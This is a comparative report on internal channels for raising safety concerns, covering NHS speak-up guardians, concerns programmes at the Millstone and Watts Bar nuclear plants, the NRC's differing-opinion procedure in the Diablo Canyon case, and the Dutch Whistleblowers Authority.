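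Some former whistleblowers want guardians to come from outside the trust for this reason. A guardian whom Martin and colleagues interviewed disagreed, saying that many of those whistleblowers had been senior doctors, who are confident people, whereas a volunteer or a member of the facilities staff might never approach an outsider. Another guardian knew most of the ward staff by name and was slow getting between meetings because people kept stopping to talk. The technician might mention the pumps to a guardian like that in a corridor weeks before she thought of phoning a helpline. But if she suspected the chief executive of hiding the problem, she would have good reason to prefer someone who did not work for the chief executive.

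Some organisations therefore hire guardians from a company. These guardians do not need a good appraisal from a hospital manager, and can't be called back to the ward when it is short of staff. University Hospitals Sussex uses The Guardian Service, which sends the trust monthly figures and a longer report every six months. The Guardian Service's (2026) report for April to September 2025 follows the national guidance on what guardians should tell their boards, including possible patient safety issues and recommendations.

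An outsourced guardian service still depends on the trust, however. The trust pays for it and can choose another supplier when the contract ends, so the company has its own reason not to upset the board. An outside guardian also has to work harder to become familiar to staff. The Guardian Service, which has a commercial interest in the finding, reports that impartial support is a critical reason people contact a guardian. Staff may well regard a guardian from another department as impartial too.

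Conditions have improved in some trusts. The National Guardian's Office reported in *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians. But in *Strengthening our foundations* (2025), it acknowledged that organisations still varied widely in how they defined and resourced the role. That document introduced a common framework for recruiting guardians, almost nine years after trusts had to start appointing them.

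The National Guardian's Office surveyed guardians in May and June 2025. *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025) reports that, besides the nine in ten respondents who would recommend the role, many called it rewarding or a privilege. Yet many still lacked enough protected time to meet workers and manage their cases, and some lacked funding or a suitable workspace. Jones and colleagues had heard much the same complaints years earlier. Because the survey left out guardians who had quit, it may overstate how widely guardians would recommend the role.

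Since the Office closed, trusts have been more responsible for supporting their guardians. A national programme of confidential psychological support runs only until 31 December 2026, after which each organisation should provide its own. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, which set out this change, recorded that people had little confidence that local support would be consistent or confidential. A guardian who is distressed by a dispute with the hospital's directors may not want to discuss it with a counsellor the hospital has hired.

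Guardians in the 2025 survey also wanted stronger authority to challenge poor practice. A right to a written answer by a fixed date would suit their impartial role better than the power to order the pumps removed from the wards.

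## Employee concerns programmes at nuclear sites

The staff of an employee concerns programme can investigate a concern themselves, whereas a guardian in an English hospital has to ask somebody else to do it. Every American nuclear plant has such a programme outside the normal management chain, according to the chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, quoted in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). An engineer who finds that a cooling valve closes too slowly would usually tell a supervisor or use the plant's corrective action programme, which tracks faults in equipment and procedures. The concerns programme is for engineers who have tried this without success or are afraid to try.

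### From intake to answer

Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut, rebuilt its concerns programme in 1997 under close NRC oversight. Callan (1998) described how it worked in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*. A trained interviewer wrote down the concern and checked the account with the employee. The interviewer could try to settle the matter informally, and kept the employee's name confidential even if the employee had not asked.

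If an informal approach failed, the programme's staff classified the concern and proposed a plan to their director. They gave priority to the concerns that mattered most for safety. An investigator then worked out whether the concern was justified and kept the employee informed throughout. Some investigators handled technical questions and others personnel matters, so that each concern went to someone who knew the subject.

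The programme called a case "resolved" once managers had approved a plan to fix the problem, and "closed" only when the work was done. The distinction is useful because a problem such as a slow valve remains until someone fixes it.

The engineer can go to the NRC at any point. The NRC calls such a report an allegation and can investigate it or refer it to the company. A referral may send the concern back to the people the engineer was trying to avoid, so it is worth asking the NRC at the start who will look into it.

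### What the law requires and what the NRC expects

The clearest legal duty is not to retaliate. The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (2011), prohibits plant operators and their contractors from discriminating against employees for protected activities, which include raising safety concerns with managers or the NRC. Discrimination covers dismissal and changes to pay or working conditions.

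The hardest part of a retaliation case is usually proving why the employer acted. In the NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999), a review team explained that the employee's concern must, more likely than not, have contributed to the decision in some meaningful way. The concern need not have been the main reason, but showing that the manager knew about it is not enough. Managers rarely admit to retaliation, so investigators mostly have to infer it from circumstances, such as a sudden change from good appraisals to bad ones.

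The NRC can punish the company, but an employee who wants a job back has to bring a separate claim to the Department of Labor. The employee can establish an initial case by showing that the employer punished them soon after they raised the concern, usually within a year. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for its decision, but the employee must ultimately prove that the concern played a part.

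The NRC's policy on a "safety conscious work environment" sets out what the agency expects, but does not bind companies as a regulation would. The NRC expects employees to feel free to raise concerns with their managers and with the agency, without fear of retaliation. It also expects managers to review concerns promptly, put the most serious first and report back. No general regulation requires a plant to have a concerns programme. A company breaks the law if it sacks an engineer for reporting a safety problem, but it may not have broken any rule if the engineer says nothing because colleagues seem frightened.

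The NRC can make its expectations binding on a particular plant by issuing an order. Its staff decide which plants need attention partly by looking at the number of allegations from each site (NRC, 1997). This number is hard to interpret, because many allegations may mean that a plant is badly run or that its workers trust the NRC more than their employer.

### Millstone before the order

Northeast Utilities, which ran Millstone's three reactors through a subsidiary, already had a concerns programme when the site became notorious for retaliation. In May 1993 the NRC proposed a $100,000 fine, partly over the harassment of Paul Blanch, a supervisor who had raised a potentially significant safety issue (*NRC Staff Proposes to Fine Northeast Nuclear Energy Company $100,000*, 1993). A second $100,000 fine followed in 1994 for the harassment of an engineer.

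The NRC proposed a third fine in June 1996, according to *NRC Staff Proposes $100,000 Fine Against Northeast Nuclear Energy Co* (1996). It concerned a contractor's radiation protection technician who had complained to the Department of Labor and whose safety concerns had led to an NRC inspection. The company laid him off in December 1994 and took him back in March 1996.

Managers at the Millstone nuclear plant knew that safety concerns were being handled badly. In January 1996 the company's own reviewers found that managers tended to punish employees who raised such concerns, and that executives had never properly supported the concerns programme. Internal reviews since 1991 had reached similar conclusions. *NRC Issues Report on Millstone Allegations* (1996) quotes an NRC group that examined ten years of cases as writing that "none of the findings of this team are new".

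The same group found that most of the concerns had little safety significance. But many pointed to potentially important problems with procedures or quality checks, and a few turned out to matter for safety. A programme that dealt only with obvious dangers would have missed most of these problems.

Technical problems, rather than retaliation, had stopped the reactors. The company shut one down for refuelling in November 1995 and, after finding problems with safety valves, shut down the other two in early 1996. In June 1996 the NRC decided that none of them could restart without its commissioners' permission. This gave the agency far more power over the company than a $100,000 fine.

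### The order and the restart

The NRC used this power in October 1996, when its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* gave the company 60 days to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to hire an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. The order required that nobody in that organisation had worked on the activities they would oversee.

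The overseers had free access to the site and reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. If a worker brought them a safety concern, they were to suggest that the worker tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker did not want to do either, the overseers had to pass the concern to the NRC.

The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose consultants included Billie Garde, later BP's deputy ombudsman. Both firms certified under oath that Little Harbor was financially independent, and the NRC interviewed each member of Little Harbor's team by telephone. The contract barred Little Harbor from working for Northeast Utilities for a year after the order ended (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*). The ban was meant to remove the temptation to write favourable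 reports in the hope of more work. But when the company later asked to keep using Little Harbor, the NRC's staff did not object. Future overseers might therefore expect a similar exception.

Northeast Utilities expanded its concerns programme from three or four full-time staff to about 25, many of them contractors. A panel of employees monitored the programme and surveyed about 300 people each quarter. Supervisors learned about the law on retaliation, and the company gave extra help to those whose staff rated them poorly.

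To restart a reactor, the company had to show four things:

- employees were willing to raise concerns
- managers assessed and resolved them effectively
- the concerns programme dealt with issues that other channels had not settled
- managers found and fixed the parts of the site where people were reluctant to speak

Little Harbor judged these against 12 signs of a strong safety culture and graded each sign from red to green. A red or low yellow grade was too low for a restart. The consultants interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, read case files and watched the programme's staff at work.

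In July 1997 Little Harbor reported that the programme's staff were not following their own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in them. By April 1998, however, 88% of the users Little Harbor contacted said they would use the programme again. This is encouraging, although the figure leaves out anyone who was too frightened to use the programme.

The number of reports is more informative because it shows where people chose to take their concerns. The table gives the figures for spring 1998.

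| Year of report | Concerns to the company | Found justified | Allegations to the NRC | Found justified | Still open at the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 53 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| 1997 | 199 | 109 | 74 | 10 | 24 |

Reports to the company doubled while allegations to the NRC barely changed. The company upheld just over half of the concerns in both years, so the increase was not mainly trivial complaints. NRC staff concluded that employees were willing to take concerns to the company. Even so, the NRC received more allegations from Millstone in 1997 than from any other American nuclear plant. Some people may also have reported the same problem to both the company and the NRC.

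The new arrangements also failed in a serious case in the summer of 1997, when two contract workers lost their jobs after questioning the manual for the plant's motor-operated valves. Their supervisor recommended the dismissals, and neither a senior company officer nor the legal and contracts departments objected, the NRC reported in *NRC Staff Proposes $88,000 Fine Against Northeast Nuclear for Discriminatory Action* (1999). The company reversed its decision after it and Little Harbor investigated.

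In response, the company set up a board of senior managers to review written reprimands, suspensions, demotions and dismissals before they took effect. The board asked whether each might be retaliation or might frighten other workers.

In May 1998 the commissioners agreed that the concerns programme was good enough for a restart. They also asked for more information about a company document that referred to a strategy to "isolate cynics", according to the NRC's *Commission Concurs with Staff on Three Millstone Restart Issues* (1998). The first reactor, Unit 3, restarted that July. Little Harbor stayed until March 1999, when the NRC lifted the order even though Travers had warned that the arrangements still showed "some fragility".

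Some employees waited much longer for an answer. In 1999 the review team found that Millstone managers had retaliated against two supervisors demoted in 1993 and another dismissed in 1995. The dismissed supervisor had reported that his boss threatened to fire him if safety modifications delayed a restart. The NRC cited the company for all three cases but did not fine it because the company had since improved, according to *NRC Announces Enforcement Actions for Discrimination at Millstone Based on Independent Review* (1999).

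The team did not find enough evidence of retaliation against three other employees, who had lost their jobs in a round of cuts in January 1996. It could not compare their ratings with those of colleagues who had stayed, because somebody had destroyed the colleagues' rating sheets. An office that protects employees should therefore make sure the employer keeps such records whenever someone who has raised a concern loses their job.

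### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had a concerns programme at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. It was also under a 2009 order from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that addressed earlier problems with how freely staff could raise concerns. Yet in March 2016 the NRC concluded that Watts Bar had a "chilled work environment" in which operators were afraid to speak up (*Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, 2016).

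The NRC had not found any serious safety violations, but it was worried that managers were influencing decisions in the control room, and it questioned whether the concerns programme worked. Managers could have noticed the problem from the programme's information, but they had not fully acted on it.

The warnings also reached people outside the programme. The NRC had received allegations, and in January 2016 TVA's inspector general, who investigates the company independently of its managers, received a complaint about the operations department (TVA Office of the Inspector General, *Request for Final Action*, 2017).

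The inspector general reported in 2017 that 75% of the concerns programme's own staff did not feel safe raising concerns. *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017), a critical summary published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, drew attention to this finding. The programme had hired two outside investigators to examine conditions at the plant. Programme staff then removed the words "chilled work environment" from the investigators' report and wrote its executive summary, using "degraded work environment", the term that TVA's lawyers had told them to use.

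Surveys in 2016 found fear of retaliation in other departments too. Only 55% of maintenance workers and 34% of security workers believed they could report problems without it. A security guard who expected retaliation would have had little reason to trust a concerns programme whose own staff were afraid, though these figures do not show how many people avoided the programme.

TVA's chief executive, Bill Johnson, said the inspector general's report was out of date because it included interviews from 2015 (Associated Press, 2017). He added that TVA had never disputed the NRC's finding and had spent a year trying to fix the problem. But the inspector general later found that TVA had not made anyone accountable for carrying out its corrective plan (*Audit finds weaknesses in how TVA makes corrective actions at nuclear plants*, Chattanooga Times Free Press). TVA was still due to brief the NRC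 on its progress in October 2018, more than two years after the letter (*NRC Holding Public Meeting on Status of TVA's Work Environment*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2018).

### What the regulator adds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an employer's concerns programme more credible because it can investigate the same concerns. If the programme tells an engineer that a valve is fine, the engineer can ask the NRC to check. The programme's investigators know this, so they have a good reason to measure the valve properly the first time.

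This works only if the NRC takes allegations seriously. At Millstone, for years, it often did not. The group that reviewed its record there found signs that its staff had treated allegations as a burden that kept them from more important work, and had reacted too weakly to claims of retaliation. (The NRC's own employees have separate procedures for technical dissent.)

Second, the NRC can keep a reactor shut. A shut reactor earns nothing, so Northeast Utilities had a strong financial reason to make its concerns programme work. Earlier fines and five years of critical internal reviews had not made it work. At Watts Bar, the NRC asked for a plan within 30 days but, as Lochbaum complained, let the plant keep running.

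The comparison supports the idea that permission to operate matters, but is far from proof, because Northeast Utilities also replaced key managers and, according to Little Harbor, was putting an "extraordinary level of resources" into the effort. A company could do both without a shutdown, though Northeast Utilities had shown little sign of doing so before 1996.

### The Hanford alternative

The council at Hanford tried to earn trust without this kind of power. Contractors and whistleblower advocates set it up in 1994 after a series of expensive, unresolved whistleblower cases. Its members included employee advocates, and employees who distrusted the company's own investigators could turn to them.

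The University of Washington reported that nearly 100 employees contacted this first council, which took on 40 cases. Millstone's programme received about five times as many concerns in 1997 alone. A council that assembles a large group for every case could not handle that many, so it is better suited to a few bitter disputes, while a concerns programme handles the rest.

The Hanford council could agree on a remedy for an individual employee. Little Harbor mainly checked whether the whole system worked, but Northeast Utilities could not dismiss Little Harbor without the NRC's agreement. The council, by contrast, closed once Fluor Hanford chose to leave it.

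## Formal technical dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

NRC engineers and inspectors sometimes disagree with the agency about whether a reactor is safe enough. They can put their technical argument in writing, and a senior official then has to answer it.

Suppose a nuclear plant asks to keep using a worn pipe, and an NRC engineer thinks her colleagues have overestimated how long it will last. The NRC expects her to talk first to her supervisor or to the managers responsible for the estimate. If they can't agree, her next step depends on whether the agency has already taken a position.

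### Objecting to a draft

An NRC employee who objects to an approval can file a nonconcurrence while the approval is still a draft. According to the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), the form has three parts: the employee's objection, comments from the employee's immediate supervisor, and a third part, the only official one, in which the agency evaluates the objection and gives its final position.

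An objection at this stage has the best chance of changing the outcome, because the agency doesn't have to withdraw a published decision. If the agency issues the approval unchanged, the engineer can raise the point again as a differing professional opinion.

### Objecting to an established position

All NRC employees can submit a differing professional opinion except the commissioners, some staff in confidential or policy-making posts, and lawyers who want to object to a position they are defending in a case. Contractors can also submit one, but they cannot appeal. The procedure does not cover personal grievances, allegations of misconduct, or anonymous objections.

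The engineer has to describe the agency's position, why she disagrees, what could happen if nothing changes, and what she would do instead. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. She can do this during working hours.

A manager can submit the objection for an employee who doesn't want to be identified, and can relay questions and answers. The NRC warns that this may not always protect the employee's identity, partly because anyone can request agency records under freedom of information law.

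A programme manager in the Office of Enforcement then checks that the objection qualifies for the procedure. The manager may also bring the engineer and the decision-maker together to seek a quick settlement. If they do not reach one, the objection goes to a panel.

The panel normally has three members, one of them chosen from a list the engineer can provide. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office, and cannot be her boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that, with one nominee on a panel of at least three, people sympathetic to the objector will not have a majority. But an impartial panel should not have a majority for either side, so where the other two members come from matters more.

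The panel first writes a short summary of the issues and asks the engineer to agree to it. This makes it harder for the panel to replace her question with an easier one. The panel must ignore her motives and qualifications.

The panel's conclusions do not bind the decision-maker, who is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. The engineer can appeal within 15 business days to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. There is no further appeal. She must carry out any work that follows from the decision, even if she still disagrees.

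When the case closes, the employee who objected can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without her name. Managers decide how much to release. The file contains her objection, the panel's report, and the decision with its reasons. The NRC keeps it for 30 years, so an engineer working on a similar pipe a decade later can check whether the reasoning still holds.

The NRC prohibits retaliation by managers or colleagues, and managers must not count an objection against anyone in an appraisal. An employee who suffers retaliation for objecting can complain to the inspector general, among others. But managers can take action against an objector for unrelated reasons, so NRC employees may face the same arguments about motive as employees at the plants it regulates. When the NRC revised the procedure in 2023, it drew on a 2018 study of reprisal among its own staff, so it evidently did not think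 a written ban was enough.

### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck spent five years as the NRC's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. The 2008 discovery of the Shoreline fault just offshore led to new studies of the local geology. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported that three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the plant's official earthquake analysis assumed. For one of them, the San Luis Bay fault, the difference was as much as 75%, according to an Associated Press story in records released by the NRC.

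Peck accepted the seismic figures but thought the NRC was comparing them with the wrong test. He explained in *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer* (2015) that PG&E had analysed the plant's resistance to earthquakes in three ways. The table gives the peak ground acceleration for each analysis in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Analysis | Peak acceleration | Purpose, according to Peck |
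|---|---|---|
| Design Earthquake | 0.2 g | Covers the strongest earthquake reasonably expected in the plant's lifetime |
| Double Design Earthquake | 0.4 g | Shows that the reactors can shut down safely after the strongest earthquake possible at the site |
| Hosgri evaluation | 0.75 g | Answers an NRC question about a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the larger Hosgri fault |

NRC staff reasoned that the three faults added no danger beyond what the agency had already considered, because the new estimates of shaking were no higher than those in the Hosgri evaluation, which the plant had passed.

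Peck replied that a higher acceleration did not make the Hosgri evaluation a harder test, because PG&E had used more lenient methods for it, such as assuming that the plant would absorb more of the shaking. By the company's own calculations, the mechanisms that move the control rods came under about twice as much stress in the 0.4 g analysis as in the 0.75 g one. Peck argued that the licence required PG&E to use the stricter method. If the plant could not pass, PG&E would need the NRC to amend the licence, and the public would be notified and could ask for a hearing. He wanted the reactors shut down until PG&E had either shown that the plant passed or obtained the amendment.

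In 2012 Peck filed a nonconcurrence, asking the NRC to cite PG&E for breaking safety standards. Within weeks the agency answered that the plant was operating safely. He submitted a differing professional opinion on 19 July 2013.

The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* includes Peck's emails about the panel. By late August he had begun to think that his objection was "lost in the system". The programme manager then told him about a possible panel member with seismic expertise. Peck replied that the objection was "really not about seismic technical issues" but about how the agency enforced a licence. He also warned that the candidate worked in the same division as a colleague who had largely shaped the NRC's position. The NRC chose someone else from that division.

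The head of the office whose position Peck disputed made the decision and, at the time, also appointed the panel. The case took 302 days, against a goal of 120, and the NRC extended the deadline four times. Some of the delay came from staff leave, a government shutdown and other work, but the panel also needed information from PG&E, and the NRC added a peer review.

The head of the office rejected Peck's view in May 2014, and the executive director upheld that decision on 9 September. The agency concluded that the plant remained within its approved design and licence, according to the NRC's *Communications Plan*, which also notes that Peck and the executive director agreed there was no immediate safety concern. Peck worried about the longer term. He thought that running a plant outside its design basis eroded its safety margins, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former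 Inspector Explains*.

Each side had a reasonable point. The plant might well have survived an earthquake on any of the three faults, even though PG&E had not shown this by the method that Peck thought the licence required. PG&E's October 2011 application to make the Hosgri method the official one gives some support to Peck's reading of the licence. Later evidence gave the NRC more support on the physical danger. In September 2014 a new PG&E study found that the Shoreline fault was longer than previously thought and could produce a slightly stronger earthquake, but still a weaker one than the Hosgri fault could.

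### A decision from inside the agency

The procedure gave Peck an answer with reasons and an appeal to a more senior official. The NRC also published the file, with his agreement, on 10 September 2014. The Associated Press had obtained his objection two weeks earlier, but the published file also included the agency's reply. The environmental group Friends of the Earth later petitioned the NRC over the same comparison with the Hosgri fault, as the NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017) records.

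Peck never got a decision from anyone outside the NRC. He complained to Senator Boxer that the agency had been "more focused on justifying past decisions" than on the issues he raised. He had lost the argument, which may have coloured his view of the procedure. But the procedure's design makes his complaint plausible, because an office head who accepts an objection may have to admit that the office allowed a plant to break the terms of its licence.

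The NRC has since made the choice of panel somewhat more independent. Under the 2023 directive, the programme manager sets up the panel with the director of enforcement, the decision-maker and the objector. The panel can consult outside experts, such as scientists at a national laboratory, but the agency still makes the final decision.

An objector can also take a safety concern to Congress or the inspector general, but neither is a good substitute for an independent technical judge. The inspector general mainly investigates misconduct and mismanagement, and a senator's staff would struggle to decide which earthquake analysis a licence requires. An AI company that copied the procedure would have no inspector general unless it created a similar office.

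### The 2026 revision

The NRC (2004) revised the procedure after an audit by the inspector general and a report by a special review panel. The latest changes, in March 2026, are mainly meant to make it faster.

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear power, Congress told the NRC to look at ways to keep a differing opinion's effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. The president ordered wider reform of the agency in May 2025. By July 2025 the NRC was already telling Congress, in *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), that it had improved how it resolved differing views.

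NRC employees use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The new target times are far shorter than the old times.

| Procedure | Before the revision | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconcurrence | 59 business days historically | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | Goal of 135 business days, not always met | 11 to 21 business days |

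The NRC plans to save time in three ways. Staff screen each objection for safety significance and spend more effort on the more serious ones. They check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish, instead of fitting the review around their normal jobs as they used to.

Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve these disagreements, many of which were not very significant for safety. He said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. In two pilots, both nonconcurrences, the NRC took an average of 7.5 business days.

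Peck's case supports part of this argument. Waiting for colleagues to return from leave did not improve the review of his objection, and reviewers with no other duties would probably have finished sooner. A faster answer is also more useful to the objector, especially if the agency is about to act on the disputed position.

The new target for a differing professional opinion leaves little time for a hard case. The whole procedure should now take no more than 21 business days. The 2023 directive gave the panel 75 just to write its report, and warned against a "schedule-driven process" that overlooked how serious or complex an issue was. In Peck's case, the panel had to wait for information from PG&E, and reviewers working to the new target could not have waited long. The pilots do not show whether the target allows enough time, because they covered only two objections to drafts. The reported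 result is how long they took, and a reviewer can finish quickly either by working full time or by asking fewer questions.

The safety screen may also prejudge the dispute. If the engineer with the worn pipe thinks it could burst and her colleagues disagree, staff cannot rate the significance of her objection without partly deciding who is right. The screen could also give too little weight to an objection like Peck's. Both sides agreed there was no immediate danger, but he was asking whether two reactors were running outside the terms of their licence.

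The check for repeated issues has a precedent in the 2023 directive, which already excluded objections that the procedure had dealt with before, unless there was significant new information. But the directive explicitly allowed an employee to raise the same concern first as a nonconcurrence and then as a differing professional opinion, as Peck did. If staff now refuse the second because the first was answered, an employee could lose the independent panel and the appeal.

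These details matter more than usual in 2026 because the NRC is rewriting many of its rules. On 25 March, for example, the commissioners approved changes to reactor inspections, including new criteria for screening findings (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur have asked the NRC for every nonconcurrence and differing professional opinion that its staff have filed about the changes made under the presidential order, together with management's responses. Their letter of 18 September gave the agency 15 days to hand over the files (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The files would show whether management's responses dealt with the objections, which can't be determined from the 7.5-day average.

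## The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority

Unlike Michael Peck at the NRC, an employee in the Netherlands who suspects serious wrongdoing can ask a separate public body to investigate the employer. The Whistleblowers Authority (Huis voor Klokkenluiders, or "House for Whistleblowers") opened on 1 July 2016. It also advises employees and helps employers prevent wrongdoing, in both the public and private sectors. Its board resigned about a year and a half after it opened, without having completed a single investigation report.

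### One body with three tasks

Members of parliament wrote the law themselves because they were disappointed with how little the government had done for whistleblowers. They introduced the bill in May 2012 and revised it after a difficult Senate debate in 2014, and it passed on 1 March 2016. The law aimed to protect whistleblowers and to help solve wrongdoing that affects society, according to *Advies voor een herstart van het Huis voor klokkenluiders* (Ruys, 2017), a report that the Authority's board requested from an outside expert.

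The Authority has departments for advice, investigation, and knowledge and prevention. The law separates the advice and investigation departments. Staff and board members belong to one or the other, and a board member who has advised on a case cannot take part in investigating it.

The interior ministry funds the Authority, but the minister cannot set its policy or ask about its cases.

### How a request moves through the Authority

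Suppose the technician with the fast pumps works in a Dutch hospital. She can phone the Authority on weekday mornings or write to it at any time. She does not have to give her name at first, but an adviser cannot help her in any depth until she does. In 2025, 17% of callers did not give their names at first, according to the Huis voor Klokkenluiders' annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026).

The adviser checks that she came across the problem through her work, so a patient harmed by a pump would have to go elsewhere. The adviser then considers whether her concern is a suspected *misstand*, the law's term for wrongdoing or danger that affects the public interest. This can take several conversations.

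Most of the help is practical. The adviser might explain how to raise the problem with the hospital's directors, or send the technician to the health inspectorate. Sometimes the Authority contacts the employer. An employee at one school reported that a chemistry classroom broke fire safety rules, and the school did nothing until the Authority got in touch. In a few cases, advisers also bring the two sides together to calm a conflict, and they worked on five of these in 2025. The talks often produce a better settlement for the employee, or at least an explanation of what the employer did about the report.

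If none of this works, the technician can ask the investigation department to look into the pumps, how the hospital has treated her, or both. The Authority investigates wrongdoing only as a last resort, so the health inspectorate would normally handle the pumps. But no other Dutch authority that receives whistleblowers' reports can investigate how an employer treated the person who reported.

The department first decides whether to accept her request, using the documents she supplies. It does not contact the hospital at this stage, because the hospital might punish her even if the Authority then declined the case. It can refuse for any of these reasons:

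- she had no working relationship with the organisation
- her complaint is an individual employment dispute or does not affect the public interest
- the law exempts the organisation, as it does the courts and intelligence services
- someone has already assessed the report
- an investigation would be impossible or disproportionate

If she is already suing the hospital over her treatment, the department often waits for the judgment, which avoids two inquiries into the same question. But many people who ask for an investigation are already in court, so the Authority's most distinctive power is often unavailable when they need it.

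An investigation ends with findings and recommendations, which the employer does not have to follow.

In 2025 the department assessed 43 requests from 35 people and did not open an investigation into any of them. The annual report gives the reasons but not how often each applied, so it is unclear whether the department is strict or mostly receives unsuitable requests. Four investigations that began in late 2024 were still running at the end of 2025. The department completed one other investigation, a shortened inquiry into a ministry's use of seconded workers, and found that the arrangement broke rules on equal treatment.

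### The failed start

The organisers had about four months to find the Authority money, offices, staff, a director and five board members. In October 2015 an official had begun exploring what it would need, but the real preparations started only when the Senate passed the law. The opening date was hard to move, partly because the temporary decree behind an existing advice centre for whistleblowers expired on 1 July 2016. When the Authority opened, its offices and computer systems were still not in order.

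The estimated budget fell from €5 million to €3 million. To help fill the gap, the interior minister decided in February 2016 to add an office that promoted integrity in the public sector, which came with its own funding. The Authority also absorbed the advice centre and a council that investigated integrity in government. Many employees of the three bodies had not wanted to merge.

Demand for advice was twice what the organisers had expected. By early November 2017 the advice department had handled or was handling 965 requests. It had classed 113 of them as whistleblowing cases and 495 as something else, and needed more information about 338. The other 19 were cases from the old advice centre.

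The investigation department received only 28 requests. By mid-October 2017 it had accepted seven, refused 14, and was still assessing the other seven. It had not completed any investigation reports. The grounds for refusal varied widely. For example, two cases did not affect the public interest enough, two belonged with a regulator, and in two a court had already given a final judgment.

Ruys found that the staff disagreed about what the Authority was for. Some advisers wanted to do everything they could for a whistleblower, and some colleagues thought they went too far. Investigators worried that employers would not see a "House for Whistleblowers" as impartial. The prevention staff feared that everyone would forget about them.

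These disagreements were sharpest over which requests to investigate. One camp thought the investigation department read the law too strictly and ignored how much weaker an employee's position is than an employer's. The other replied that the law did not allow the department to consider this. When the department refused a request, advisers often helped the whistleblower write an appeal explaining why their colleagues in the department were wrong. Some whistleblowers heard conflicting views from different people at the Authority.

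The board could not settle the matter. Its five members held firm, differing opinions and reopened decisions they had already made. In September 2017 one of them emailed the others that the board was a large part of the problem, and the email reached almost the whole staff. Ruys recommended that all five step down, though he said he was not judging their individual abilities. They left at the end of 2017 and an interim board took over. A new chair started in July 2018, and the board was complete again in March 2019.

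### Why it went wrong

Haste explains the state of the offices on the first day, but it explains less well what was still missing in December 2017. By then the Authority had been open for 17 months, and the board had not adopted rules for its own work or protocols for giving advice and carrying out investigations.

A lack of money does not explain much of the early failure either. The Authority was within its budget when Ruys reported, and the board had already paid for extra temporary staff in both departments. Board members expected the investigation department to run short of people once it was working at full capacity, but so far it had accepted only seven cases and finished none.

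The legal separation between advice and investigation made cooperation harder, but the Authority still completed investigations under the original law. It published the first, about the dumping of soil, in May 2019, and three more in 2020.

The Authority's unclear purpose did more damage. Parliament had changed the bill repeatedly without settling how its two aims fitted together. Ronald van Raak, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Senate in 2016 that the Authority's goal was to investigate wrongdoing and find out how to solve it. Yet six of the first seven requests it accepted were only about how an employer had treated someone.

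A stronger board might have settled the Authority's purpose itself. The Authority began to publish investigations after the board changed, which suggests that leadership mattered, although its working methods were changing too. The most convincing explanation is that Parliament left the Authority's purpose unclear, and the board had no time to agree on one before the Authority opened and failed to do so afterwards.

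### What the 2020 evaluation could show

The government commissioned the research firm KWINK to evaluate the law. In *Evaluatie Wet Huis voor klokkenluiders*, Van Mil, Reijerman and colleagues (2020) reported large backlogs, disorganised administration and poor cooperation between departments in the Authority's early years. They could not yet judge the new board, which had been complete for little more than a year and was still working through old cases.

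They also warned that they had many opinions about the law but few facts. Nobody had measured how often employers punished whistleblowers before the law took effect, so later figures had no baseline. Nobody knew how many employees had kept quiet, or had reported a problem to an employer who then solved it. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 44 people who had reported wrongdoing or considered it, and 13 answered. Of the 293 employers they approached for a telephone survey, 86 took part, and these may have been the better organised ones.

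The evaluation is therefore useful for understanding how the Authority worked, but it cannot show whether whistleblowers were any safer because of it.

### Advice and investigation under one roof

Many of the people KWINK consulted wanted to split the Authority in two. They argued that an employer will always suspect an investigator whose colleagues are advising the accuser. A separate investigating body might have more authority, and both employers and employees might be more willing to use it.

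A single body has advantages too. An adviser who knows how investigators assess requests can give the technician a realistic idea of her chances. Both departments can use the same definition of wrongdoing, which they failed to do in 2017. Splitting the body would create two very small organisations, each needing its own computer systems and cover for absent staff.

*Bijlage bij evaluatie Wet Huis voor klokkenluiders* (Van Mil and Reijerman, 2020) examines four other Dutch public bodies that combine tasks of this kind. All four normally kept the same person from doing both jobs in one case. One had a single pool of staff who mediated in some disputes and decided others. Some bodies restricted access to digital files, and one made employees sign a declaration before each case that they had not been involved in it earlier.

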